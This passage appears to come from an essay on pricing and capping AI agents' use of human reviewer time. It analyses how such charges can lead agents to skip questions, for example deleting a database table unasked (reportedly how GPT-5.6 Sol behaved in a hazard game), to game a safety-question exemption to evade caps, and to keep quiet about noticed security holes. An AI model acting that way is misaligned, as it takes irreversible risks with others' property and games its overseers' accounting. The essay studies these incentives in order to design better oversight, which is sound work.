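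More rules also mean more work for the operator, who has to set the prices, update the list of channels and handle exceptions. If that takes an engineer two weeks, it costs $4,800 at a dollar a minute. The operator recovers that after preventing about 124 untested fixes like route B. An operator whose agents already test their fixes would gain nothing from those rules. For a small team, a generous token cap, an instruction to test and a short list of permitted channels may be enough.

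### Questions that agents should ask

The strongest objection to charging for people's time is that agents may stop asking questions they ought to ask. In the earlier example of an ambiguous bug report, guessing cost an expected $3.45 and asking the user cost $1. With an extra charge of $1.50, asking costs $2.50 and is still cheaper than guessing. With an extra charge of $3, asking costs $4, so the agent guesses and the full cost rises from $1 to $3.45.

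In that example, the loss from a wrong guess comes out of the agent's own budget. If somebody else suffers the harm, even a tiny charge for asking can be too high. Suppose an agent is about to delete a database table that it believes nobody uses, with a 1% chance that it is wrong and a $10,000 loss if it is. Asking first saves the company an expected $100 but saves the agent's budget nothing, so a charge for one minute is enough to stop the agent from asking. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved much like this in Malenfant's hazard game.

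Caps create the same problem. If reviewer time is capped at 10 minutes and the final review takes 5, the agent can ask five one-minute questions but not a sixth, whatever it is about.

One solution is to make better questions use less of the budget. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) counts an agent's questions and adds an extra amount for those that are demanding or avoidable. The extra amount for an avoidable question is 1 − v/10, where v is the question's value as scored by a language model, so a score of 9 adds 0.1 and a score of 1 adds 0.9. Asking for a size the shopper hasn't mentioned can be valuable, while asking for a price shown on the product page is avoidable. Pareto-Dominant Clarification limits the average number of questions across many training tasks, so the agent can ask more than the average on an unclear task. Neither method protects safety questions unless the scoring counts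 harm to people outside the task.

An operator can instead exempt safety questions from every charge and cap, but this creates a loophole if the agent decides which questions concern safety. On route B, the agent could get 40 of the reviewer's 45 minutes by asking questions such as "Is it safe to apply this change?" Only the other 5 minutes would count, so the route would pass every cap. Its counted cost would be $0.30 + $0.40 + $5.00 = $5.70, less than A's $6.90, but its full cost would still be $45.70.

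The operator can narrow the loophole by basing the exemption on the agent's action instead of the wording of its question. Software outside the model would recognise actions such as deleting data or sending money and ask the reviewer for approval. Muruaga's system enforces approvals outside the model in this way. The reviewer answers only yes or no, so the agent can't use the question to get help with debugging. But a fixed list of actions misses dangers that nobody anticipated, such as a security hole that the agent notices in a nearby file.

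For those, the operator could let every warning through at once and settle the charge afterwards. Linux does this with some disk work. When delaying the work might harm other groups, it lets the work proceed, charges it to the group that caused it and slows that group down later. A reviewer could cancel the charge for any warning that was reasonable when the agent sent it, even if it proved false. If only correct warnings were exempt and four in five were false alarms, most of the agent's warnings would count against its budget, and it would again have a reason to keep quiet.
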